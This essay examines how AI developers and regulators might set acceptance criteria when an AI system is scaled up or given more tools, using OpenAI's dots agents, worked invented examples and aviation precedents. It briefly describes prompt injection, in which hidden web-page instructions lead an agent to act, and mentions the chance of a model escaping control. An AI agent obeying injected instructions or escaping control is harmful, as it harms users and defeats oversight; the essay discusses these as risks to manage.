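# Acceptance criteria for deploying AI systems at larger scale or greater capability

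## What changes when an AI system is used more or can do more

An acceptance criterion for an AI system is a rule about how low the risk from the system must be before its developer may proceed. A developer or regulator sets the rule before making the decision. The decision may concern a first release, but often the developer wants to offer an existing system to more people, connect it to more tools, or give it a more capable underlying model. The earlier approval relied on evidence from before the change, so someone must decide whether that approval still holds.

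A current example is OpenAI's "dots", AI agents inside ChatGPT that carry out tasks through software as well as answering questions. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers to its $100-a-month Pro plan and opened them to the $20-a-month Plus plan in December, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In the same announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A dot runs all the time and acts without a prompt. It can sign in to websites with the user's permission and pay for purchases if the user confirms each payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

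Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that dots started with a limited rollout because they need a lot of computing power and because starting small would help the company and its users learn how people use them. More efficient models then made the wider release feasible. Those are good reasons to stage a product launch, but they don't establish how much harm the larger deployment will do or whether that amount is acceptable. Answering those questions requires a few definitions and some multiplication.

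### Risk and its parts

Safety engineers define *risk* by the likelihood and severity of a harm. General management standards use the word for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe both usages in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and prefer the safety definition for advanced AI, because the main concern is harm to people.

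An acceptance criterion based on the likelihood of failure means little unless it specifies a unit. Ziosi and colleagues give an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines double their flying and the probability per hour stays the same, they still meet the criterion, but the expected number of such failures doubles.

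The *failure rate* of an AI system is the chance of a harmful failure per stated unit of use, such as a task, a mile or an hour. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which failures can occur: the number of tasks, users, miles or running agents. *Consequence* is the harm done if a failure occurs. Multiplying them gives *aggregate harm*, the expected harm over all use in a period:

aggregate harm = exposure × failure rate × average consequence

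The monthly cost of failures is the number of tasks, times failures per task, times the average cost per failure. This is true by definition for a past month, but for a future month it is a forecast, and somebody has to defend the estimate of each factor.

The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure, even though it looks more like a plain measurement than the other factors do. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 safety-test prompts 100 times each on two small language models and had an automated judge label every response. Counting only harmful responses, Gemma 3N E4B failed about 5,400 times per 100,000 responses and GPT-OSS-20B about 1,300 times. Adding cases where a model complied when it should have refused raised Gemma's rate to 19,500 and GPT-OSS's to only 1,700. Adding gibberish as well left Gemma's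 rate unchanged and raised GPT-OSS's to 7,800. Gemma's failure rate was therefore about four, eleven or two and a half times that of GPT-OSS, depending on the definition. The rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because the prompts deliberately probe for unsafe behaviour, but the sensitivity to definitions very likely does.

### An invented assistant

In this invented example, an AI assistant carries out 10 million tasks a month. It has 2 serious failures per million tasks, each causing $5,000 of harm. That makes 20 failures and $100,000 of harm a month.

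The developer now expands the deployment. First, people use the assistant ten times as much. Then the developer also gives it new tools, and each failure does four times as much harm.

| Invented scenario | Tasks a month | Failures per million tasks | Harm per failure | Failures a month | Aggregate harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 2 | $5,000 | 20 | $100,000 |
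| Ten times the use | 100 million | 2 | $5,000 | 200 | $1,000,000 |
| Ten times the use, four times the harm per failure | 100 million | 2 | $20,000 | 200 | $4,000,000 |
| Same enlargement, harm held at the old level | 100 million | 0.05 | $20,000 | 5 | $100,000 |

Together, the two increases multiply harm by 40, though neither looks extreme alone. To cancel that out, the failure rate must fall 40-fold, from one failure in 500,000 tasks to one in 20 million. Halving the failure rate would be a notable improvement, but aggregate harm would still be 2 million dollars a month, twenty times the starting figure.

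*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In the same example, suppose that the assistant would make 20 serious errors per million tasks without safeguards, and that a confirmation prompt lets users catch 18 of them. The 2 failures per million in the table are then residual failures, and that figure depends on users reading the prompt. Other safeguards reduce the harm from each failure. A spending cap, for example, limits the cost of each bad purchase without changing how many occur. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes protections of this general kind for dots: secure workspaces, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts.

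*Margin* is the limit minus the estimated risk. If the developer of the invented assistant had set a limit of 2 million dollars of harm a month, the margin would start at 1.9 million. Ten times the use would cut it to 1 million. With the costlier failures as well, the estimated risk would exceed the limit by 2 million.

These figures are all averages, which can hide large differences between months. Broadwater uses the first half of the identity, expected failures = number of queries × failure probability, and calls it a first-order approximation that assumes independent responses under fixed conditions. The average doesn't depend on independence, since expected failures add up whether or not they occur together, but the spread does. If the assistant's failures are independent, most months will have between 11 and 29 of them. If instead one faulty update causes 240 failures in a single month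 and the other eleven months have none, the yearly average is still 20 a month, but the bad month costs 1.2 million dollars.

### More use, worse failures, a different failure rate

An enlargement can change any of the factors in the identity, and it matters which, because different evidence bears on each.

More use of the same system raises exposure, whether the developer adds users or lets existing users do more. When OpenAI released an earlier agent, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, it gave Pro subscribers 400 messages a month and most other paying users 40. A dot keeps working between messages, so a message count would not capture most of what it does. Mediasat reported that OpenAI temporarily raised the usage limits for dots on several plans alongside the December expansion. Exposure per subscriber can therefore grow at the same time as the number of subscribers.

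A failure can do more harm when an AI system is more capable, has more tools or acts with more autonomy. If a chatbot misreads an airline's refund policy, it gives a wrong answer, and the user may notice before acting on it. An agent with the user's password and a means of payment can act on the same mistake and cancel the ticket. Greater access also raises the stakes of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, hoping an agent will follow them. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that successful attacks "can have greater impact" because ChatGPT agent can act directly. With more autonomy, a mistake can also continue for longer because people check the work at fewer points.

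Capability also matters even when a model has no tools, since a model that knows more can give more dangerous help to someone who wants to do harm. Developers of the most advanced systems mostly handle this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds are proxies for risk and do not express it in terms of likelihood and severity.

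The failure rate can rise or fall when a system is used more or can do more. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but new tools create new ways to fail, and new users bring tasks that nobody tried during testing. Forlini reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI began routing different dots tasks to different underlying models, several of them newer or cheaper than the flagship that dots had relied on. Applying a failure rate measured before such a change to the system after it requires assuming that failures per unit of use will be no more frequent after the expansion than before, which may be called the unchanged-rate assumption.

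### Why one release often brings all three

These changes usually happen together because they cause each other. A cheaper model lets the developer offer the product on a cheaper plan, which brings in more users. A more capable model makes it worthwhile to add a browser or a payment tool. Users who see the system succeed give it more important work. The December expansion of dots followed this pattern. OpenAI attributed it to more capable and more efficient models, and it gave more people access to agents that could by then also sign in to websites and pay for things.

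For ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI strengthened the controls from an earlier product and added new ones, but still concluded in the product announcement that "expanded tools and broader user reach mean its overall risk profile is higher". This statement does not separate how much of the added risk came from greater exposure, through broader reach, and how much from greater consequence, through expanded tools. A reader trying to check the decision would want to know both.

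On a single day in July 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model, merged its coding agent Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent mode for office workers. *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an article by 董 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in February and 5 million in early June. Within days of the July release, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had passed 8 million, and Altman put the week's growth in agent use at 2.5 times. Meanwhile, OpenAI was adjusting the product to handle the load, including by shortening the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000.

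If serious failures had doubled that month, the count alone could not have shown whether the new model was worse, the new users were doing different things, or the system was failing at the same rate on more tasks. A developer can tell these apart only by separately recording how much the system is used, how often it fails and how much harm each failure causes, and by breaking these figures down by model version and type of task.

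### How fast use is growing

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 1.2 billion in December 2026, according to OpenAI disclosures reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The 50% growth from October 2025 to December 2026, about fourteen months, would raise total harm by 50% if nothing else changed. A moderately better model could plausibly offset that increase.

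Agent use has grown much faster, and the number of users understates this growth. The Russian technology site iXBT reported on agent use among OpenAI's research staff in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The work that agents did for each researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" a day, where one workday is eight hours of continuous running. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. The agents also completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

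The share of those research tasks that agents did not complete fell from 77% to 54%, but if the amount of work rose elevenfold, agents would still leave far more tasks uncompleted than before. An uncompleted research task is usually a nuisance and seldom a harmful failure, but the example shows how a system can fail less often and still produce more failures in total.

All these figures come from OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, made the same complaint about the company's June data on agent use. A research laboratory's staff are also far from typical users, so their habits are a better guide to where heavy use may go than to where it is now.

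### What an approval has to settle

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating at each stage whether "the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as sufficient.

A developer or regulator first has to decide what kind of limit an acceptance criterion sets. It might be a probability per task, a total for the year, a comparison with an earlier model or a level of capability, and a system can meet one of these limits and fail another. For example, if a hypothetical assistant does one cent of expected harm per task and is then used ten times as much, its expected harm per task stays the same but its expected harm per month is ten times as large.

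People can also disagree about whether harm should be allowed to grow beneath the limit. Under a ceiling of 2 million dollars a month, an increase from 100,000 dollars to 1 million is acceptable. One could defend this increase because a ceiling is meant to allow it and the extra users get extra benefits, or argue that a developer who can cheaply prevent some of the additional 900,000 dollars of harm ought to do so, whatever the ceiling allows. The identity cannot settle that disagreement, because it gives the size of the harm but not who should bear it or what would justify it.

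Finally, the failure rate may not hold at the larger scale. The second row of the table assumes, without evidence, the same 2 failures per million as the first row. If the true rate at the larger scale is 5 per million, harm comes to 2.5 million dollars a month, which exceeds the ceiling, although the expansion was expected to use only half of it.

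## Fixed limits, comparisons with a baseline, and duties to reduce risk

The developer's choice of rule determines whether the invented assistant may go from $100,000 to $1 million of harm a month. A fixed limit sets the maximum acceptable risk. A comparison with a baseline tests whether the new system is more dangerous than something else, such as the model it replaces. A duty to reduce risk requires the developer to take every precaution whose cost is not far out of proportion to the harm it prevents, even when the risk is already below the limit. Industries often combine these rules, but the rules can lead to different decisions about the same expansion.

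### Fixed limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a fixed limit a *risk threshold* and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. One of their examples is a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A developer can apply such a limit directly, by estimating the risk and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit. The developer can also work backwards, for example by tracing the steps by which a model could contribute to a biological attack, working out how much help with those steps would push the risk over the limit, and testing models for that level of ability. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose several tiers of expected harm, each with a response decided in advance.

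Koessler and colleagues argue that choosing a limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to conclude afterwards that whatever risk it measured is acceptable. It also lets the company express very different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, and spend its safety budget consistently across them. They add that if a regulator sets only the limit, the company can choose its own safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly.

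All this depends on a usable estimate of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues think estimates for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, are still too unreliable. There are few past incidents to count, and developers, who know what their models can do, know less than governments about who might misuse them. A limit also tempts a company to lower its risk estimate beforehand instead of moving the limit afterwards. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario into steps and having different people assess each one. For a biological attack, separate assessors would estimate how much a model helps with the idea, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

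Even with good risk estimates, someone has to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people was 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK and 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, a 100,000-fold difference. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries. Maritime regulators instead calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. That method would suit AI poorly if much of AI's benefit, such as scientific discoveries, isn't reflected in revenue.

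Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them on their own until risk estimates improve. This seems right for rare catastrophes, but less persuasive for frequent, modest harms such as mistaken purchases, because a developer with good records can count those.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that some risks may be too severe for any benefit to justify. These "intolerable risks" include severe harm to public safety, human rights or the economy. They recommend acting at roughly the point where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes severe. If anyone will be able to download a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they suggest a limit as low as halfway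 to human expert ability.

Raman and colleagues also distinguish between comparing the limit with the average estimate and comparing it with the top of the plausible range. If the invented assistant's harm after an expansion is probably $1 million a month but could plausibly be anywhere from $400,000 to $2.4 million, the average estimate is within a $2 million limit but the top of the range exceeds it. In that case, they would have the developer collect more data before deciding. Developers of frontier models differ in how much buffer they leave between test results and thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

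The Berkeley recommendations are a template, and Raman and colleagues say they do not draw the red lines themselves. One of their sample limits, on the spread of misinformation, has "x%" and "y%" in place of figures, which someone would have to supply before the limit could be used to stop a release.

### Why compute thresholds are only filters

Some rules depend on a model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, used a threshold of 10^26. Koessler and colleagues argue against using these thresholds as acceptance criteria, even though they resemble fixed limits on risk.

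Compute is an indirect measure of potential harm, because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. But a developer can measure and forecast compute early, so a regulator can use it to pick out the models that need closer examination. Under the EU Act, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, among other duties, but is not automatically barred from releasing it. A model below the threshold may still be unsafe to release.

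Compute thresholds are especially poor measures of expansion. The hypothetical assistant can gain ten times as many users and a payment tool without any change in the compute used to train its model.

### Comparisons with a baseline

European transport regulation contains a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway replacing its signals, for example, would have to show that the new ones are at least as safe as the best in use. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which one risk may rise if other risks fall by at least as much. The new signals could then cause more false stops if they prevented enough collisions.

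*Marginal risk* is the usual term in AI for the risk that a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. EU rules for general-purpose models use a similar idea when they refer to a model as "similarly safe or safer" than another.

Comparisons can avoid the hardest part of setting a fixed limit, which is estimating absolute risk. *MARIA* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI systems that replace existing processes, addresses cases where nobody may know the right answers against which to score either system. Outcomes can arrive years later or never, and people may have assumed for decades that the old process was safe. *MARIA* proposes estimating the difference in risk between the two systems without determining the absolute risk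 of either.

A worked example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has the same weakness as many comparisons. It compares pairs of human evaluators with human-AI pairs at scoring bids for a contract (tender evaluation), using 200 synthetic cases. The human-AI pairs had an inconsistency rate 0.2% lower, and the paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse. With 200 cases, a gap that small is probably indistinguishable from chance. Consistency is also only a proxy for safety, since two evaluators who make the same mistake agree perfectly.

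Some risks have no obvious baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a harm without language models, using historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimates how much risk the models add. This works for cyberattacks, which people carried out long before AI, but it doesn't work in the same way for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

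Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A developer who reports only that a new model is "5% riskier" omits the most important number, the absolute increase in risk.

Fixed limits and comparisons can overlap. Raman and colleagues' recommended limit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. This is a fixed limit on marginal risk, but how useful a model can be before reaching it changes if the baseline changes.

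### A duty to reduce risk

A different requirement, that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), grew out of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Koessler and colleagues explain that a risk typically meets this standard when the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The nuclear, aerospace and maritime industries have since adopted versions of it.

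In practice, regulators often combine ALARP with two fixed limits. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If a plant's risk is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the upper limit, its operator still has to make any improvement that passes this cost test.

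Critics of ALARP say that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. It is vague, because "grossly disproportionate" does not specify a ratio. Applying it also requires estimating how much harm each precaution would prevent, so it has the same measurement problems as a fixed limit. But it does address the complaint that a developer well under a fixed limit has no reason to take even inexpensive precautions.

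### The invented assistant under each rule

The assistant initially performs 10 million tasks and causes $100,000 of harm a month, or one cent per task. The fixed limit is $2 million of harm a month. Suppose the comparison with a baseline requires an enlarged version to do no more harm per task than the current one.

Applying the duty to reduce risk requires a few more assumptions. Harm below $20,000 a month is broadly acceptable and harm above $2 million a month is unacceptable, which keeps the hundredfold gap between the nuclear limits. The developer could add an automated second check on risky actions. This check would prevent 60% of serious failures and cost $720,000 a month regardless of usage. A cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than five times the harm prevented.

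| Invented scenario | Harm a month | Fixed limit of $2 million | No more harm per task than now | Duty to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | Pass | Baseline: 1 cent | Check costs 12 times the harm prevented: may omit it |
| Same use, four times the harm per failure | $400,000 | Pass | Fail: 4 cents | Check costs 3 times the harm prevented: must add it |
| Ten times the use | $1,000,000 | Pass | Pass: 1 cent | Check costs 1.2 times the harm prevented: must add it |
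| Thirty times the use | $3,000,000 | Fail | Pass: 1 cent | Must get below $2 million, whatever the cost |
| Ten times the use, four times the harm per failure | $4,000,000 | Fail | Fail: 4 cents | Must get below $2 million, whatever the cost |

If use grows thirtyfold, the expansion passes the per-task comparison with the baseline but exceeds the fixed limit, because the comparison ignores the number of tasks. If use stays the same but failures cost more, the expansion fails the comparison even though it is $1.6 million below the fixed limit.

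At ten times the use, both of those rules allow the expansion as it stands, but the duty to reduce requires the check first. The check would cut harm from $1 million to $400,000 a month. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, since it costs $720,000 and prevents $600,000 of harm, but ALARP deliberately favours safety. The result under ALARP also depends on scale. The same check is unreasonable at 10 million tasks a month and required at 100 million, because its cost stays the same while the harm it prevents grows tenfold.

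The result of the comparison depends heavily on the baseline. If human assistants cause five cents of harm per task, every row of the table passes, including the one with $4 million of harm a month. That might be a good argument for the expansion if the AI system takes over tasks people were already doing. The argument is weaker if most of the tasks are new, because those tasks caused no earlier harm for the system to replace.

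### When the baseline moves

Suppose the developer replaces the assistant's model ten times, each time checking only that the new release is at most 10% worse than the previous one. If every release is 10% worse, risk after ten releases is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times what it was. With no growth in use, harm rises from $100,000 to about $259,000 a month, although nobody approved an increase of that size. If the developer had compared each release with the original model, the second would have failed because it was 21% worse. Harm would not exceed the fixed limit of $2 million until the 32nd release.

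This is a worst case, since some releases will be safer than their predecessors. A rule that allows no increase in risk, as GAMAB nominally does, would also prevent the drift if the developer could measure risk exactly. But every test has some error, so a developer can show only that a new release is no worse than the last one, within some tolerance. A rise from 20 serious failures a month to 22 would be hard to distinguish from the assistant's ordinary monthly variation.

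Stating the tolerance in absolute terms slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Ten increases of $10,000 a month take the harm from $100,000 to $200,000. Smaller steps don't stop it either. Twenty releases that are each 5% worse multiply risk by nearly 2.7. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes this point about small steps and adds that the number of developers also matters. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post mentions a possible cap on how fast marginal risk may increase, which would at least make step size irrelevant.

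*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Raman and colleagues also warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to "exponential growth in risk", which would happen if each model increased risk by the same percentage.

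Alaga and Chen ask developers to state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes too high. A pre-AI baseline makes accumulated risk visible, though it probably gets harder to use as fewer people do the relevant work without AI. Adding a fixed ceiling on total risk to the comparison would address the accumulation more directly. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks mostly lack a way to judge total risk, and that they tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, leaving the total implicit.

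### If an equivalent model is already available

The best defence of a post-AI baseline is that withholding a model, or protecting it more heavily, does little to reduce risk if an equivalent is available elsewhere. If one chatbot refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can use another, and the company still bears the cost of its safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six developers had referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, in their safety frameworks by October 2025.

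Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitive, but show that it assumes the criminal knows the other model can help, can easily switch to it, and would gain no more from using both models than from using either one. They consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. The company also has to assess its competitor's model and safeguards correctly from outside, when developers struggle to assess their own.

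The defence mostly fails for accidents, because their harm grows with the number of people exposed. If the invented assistant's developer dropped the confirmation prompt because a competitor had none, 100 million monthly tasks would produce 2,000 serious failures instead of 200, and the competitor's users would be no better off. Loss of control is similar. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second such model could double the probability.

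Other industries rarely accept the argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. They mention a partial precedent in biosecurity, where one more laboratory studying a virus that many others already study may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight.

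The defence is strongest for models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall them and an attacker can keep using them whatever other developers do. But that permanence makes them a poor baseline for further open releases. The baseline may fall again if a company withdraws a model it hosts, whereas each open release justified by the previous one raises it permanently. Raman and colleagues reject that justification as "bad risk management policy".

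## What a limit counts: one use, one system or all harm in a year

The hypothetical assistant still met a limit on harm per task when its use grew thirtyfold, but it exceeded a limit on harm per month.

A regulator could also count harm per user, per developer or across all developers. To compare these units, suppose the assistant starts with 1 million users, 10 million tasks a month and $100,000 of monthly harm. Use then grows tenfold in one of four ways, while the failure rate and the harm per failure stay the same. Any new assistant is identical to the original and attracts a million users of its own.

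| What the limit counts | Start | Ten times the users | Same users, ten times the tasks | Developer launches nine more assistants | Nine other developers launch one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| One user, per month | 10 cents | 10 cents | $1 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| One system, per month | $100,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
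| One developer, per month | $100,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| All developers, per month | $100,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Growth in use alone can never breach a limit on harm per task. It can breach a limit per user only if each person uses AI more, and a limit per system only if that system is used more. Only the total harm across all developers rises with every kind of growth.

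A limit per system also depends on where one system ends and another begins. A developer with a limit of $2 million a month could split one assistant into ten specialised ones and claim a separate limit for each. Ziosi and colleagues say an organisation has to define system boundaries at the planning stage, when it also decides how much risk is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit covering fewer kinds of accident should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. The US regulator of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, it replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the old sum of 90. The period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches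 the business cycle, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a 12-month limit could miss that harm.

### If one use is acceptable, are a billion?

A defender of limits per use has a good argument. Suppose that each time someone asks the assistant to book a flight, the booking saves 50 cents' worth of time and carries one cent of expected harm. A billion bookings then bring $500 million of benefit and $10 million of harm. If every one of those bookings was worth making, it seems arbitrary to stop partway because total harm has reached some ceiling. The argument needs four premises:

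1. The benefit of each use justifies its risk.
2. Benefits grow in step with use.
3. Harms merely add up.
4. The people who bear the risk share the benefit.

An average can hide uses whose benefit doesn't justify their risk. If one booking in 100 carries a dollar of expected harm and the rest are harmless, the average is still one cent, but the risky booking's expected harm is twice its benefit. A limit per use works better if the developer applies it separately to each type of task.

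Benefits may also grow more slowly than use, because people tend to hand over their most valuable tasks first. Suppose the first 10 million tasks are worth 50 cents each and the next 90 million only half a cent each. The average benefit over all 100 million is about 5.5 cents, well above the one cent of harm, but each of the 90 million added tasks does more harm than good. The developer therefore has to judge an expansion by the benefits and harms of the added use, because the average over all use can mislead.

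The average harm per failure can rise as failures become more common, if there are too many for the usual means of repair. A bank's fraud team that can reverse 200 mistaken payments a month may not be able to reverse 2,000.

A catastrophe that needs to happen only once poses a different problem. If each of *N* independent uses has a probability *p* of causing it, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

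With *p* at one in a billion, the assistant's original 120 million tasks a year give an 11% chance of at least one catastrophe that year. Ten times as many tasks raise the chance to 70%, and 10 billion tasks make a catastrophe almost certain. If failures cluster, the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives. Broadwater notes that shared model state or server problems can link one response to another in this way.

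The defender can reply that expected harm per task should already include the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $100 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds ten cents to the expected harm of each task, which a 50-cent benefit still outweighs. If it would cost a trillion dollars, the same chance adds $1,000, and even one task is unacceptable. The reply is fair, so the formula alone doesn't refute the defender's argument. But the argument requires a dollar value for the catastrophe, and nobody has a convincing one for an event from which a society could not recover. People may reasonably want to cap the total chance of such an event, whatever the benefits, which means limiting *N* as well as *p*.

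The assumption that the people at risk also benefit fails when the assistant harms someone who doesn't use it, for example by sending a user's contacts a malicious link. Suppose half of the assistant's 240 serious failures a year hurt non-users, and there are 100 million non-users. Each has a 1.2 in a million chance of being hurt in a year. With ten times the use, the chance rises to 12 in a million, although non-users gain nothing and never agreed to the risk. A limit on the risk to each exposed person, including bystanders, would constrain this growth. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators in other industries use such a limit, often a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.

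Totals can mislead in the opposite direction when the system replaces something more dangerous. If human assistants cause five cents of harm per task, as in the earlier comparison, each task the AI assistant takes over prevents four cents of harm, and each new task adds one cent. Expansion therefore lowers total harm if more than a fifth of the added tasks are replacements. With 90 million extra tasks a month, half of them replacements, monthly harm across society falls by $1.35 million, but the harm attributed to the AI system rises by $900,000. A ceiling on that system's harm could block an expansion that makes people safer. Robotaxi companies use their crash records to make this kind of argument.

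The argument that a billion uses are acceptable if one use is acceptable is therefore strongest for repairable harms to willing users who keep getting comparable benefits. It is weak for harm to bystanders and for irreversible catastrophes, which need a limit per exposed person or a limit on total harm.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour began as a total that British regulators divided into parts. When they certified Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that such failures should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking this would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which they considered impractical. They instead assumed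 that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic "failure conditions", meaning ways in which its systems could fail and cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts this history in its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A European counterpart, *AMJ 25.1309*, describes the figure of 100 failure conditions as arbitrary.

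The limit therefore applies to each way of failing separately. An aircraft with 100 failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would suffer a catastrophe about once in 10 million hours, and one with 300 would suffer about three in the same time. The FAA warns that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate. With narrow exceptions, it also forbids designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Calculating that the failure has a one-in-a-billion chance is not enough if experience indicates that it can occur.

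The FAA also defines this standard in words, as a catastrophic failure condition not being expected to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. Unlike the hourly limit, this definition depends on scale. If a type flies 50 million hours in total, a failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour has an expected count of 0.05, which fits the definition. If the type flies 2 billion hours, the expected count is two, so the aircraft no longer fits the definition even though it still meets the hourly limit.

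Even the verbal definition applies separately to each new type of aircraft. The FAA aims for no such failure on any airliner the rule covers, but it decides on one application at a time. If the expected number of failures is 0.05 for each of 20 types, the expected total is one.

An AI developer who adopted a limit of one in a billion per task would be copying the final figure in the Concorde calculation without the total it was derived from. The invented assistant performs 100 million tasks a month, so it reaches a billion in ten months. Each type of catastrophe whose probability was at the limit would therefore occur about once every ten months on average.

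### Why a steady accident rate was not enough

An hourly limit on design failures did not stop the number of crashes from growing with traffic. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* projected a major accident worldwide every two or three weeks by about 2005, even though the accident rate was still falling. According to *Improving Air Safety* in Issues in Science and Technology, the rate for jet airlines had in fact largely levelled out during the 1980s and 1990s, while the FAA expected US commercial aviation to grow by 37% from 1999 to 2007.

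GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated that if flying grew as projected and the fatal accident rate did not improve, fatal accidents could increase even though an individual flight would be no more dangerous than before. Fatal accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, could rise from 380 a year to 484 by 2007, and fatal commercial accidents could reach nine a year.

Two 1997 government reports, the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* and the National Civil Aviation Review Commission's *Avoiding Aviation Gridlock and Reducing the Accident Rate*, recommended cutting the accident rate by 80% within a decade. With traffic up 37%, a 27% cut in the rate would have kept the number of accidents steady, while an 80% cut would have reduced the number by about 73%.

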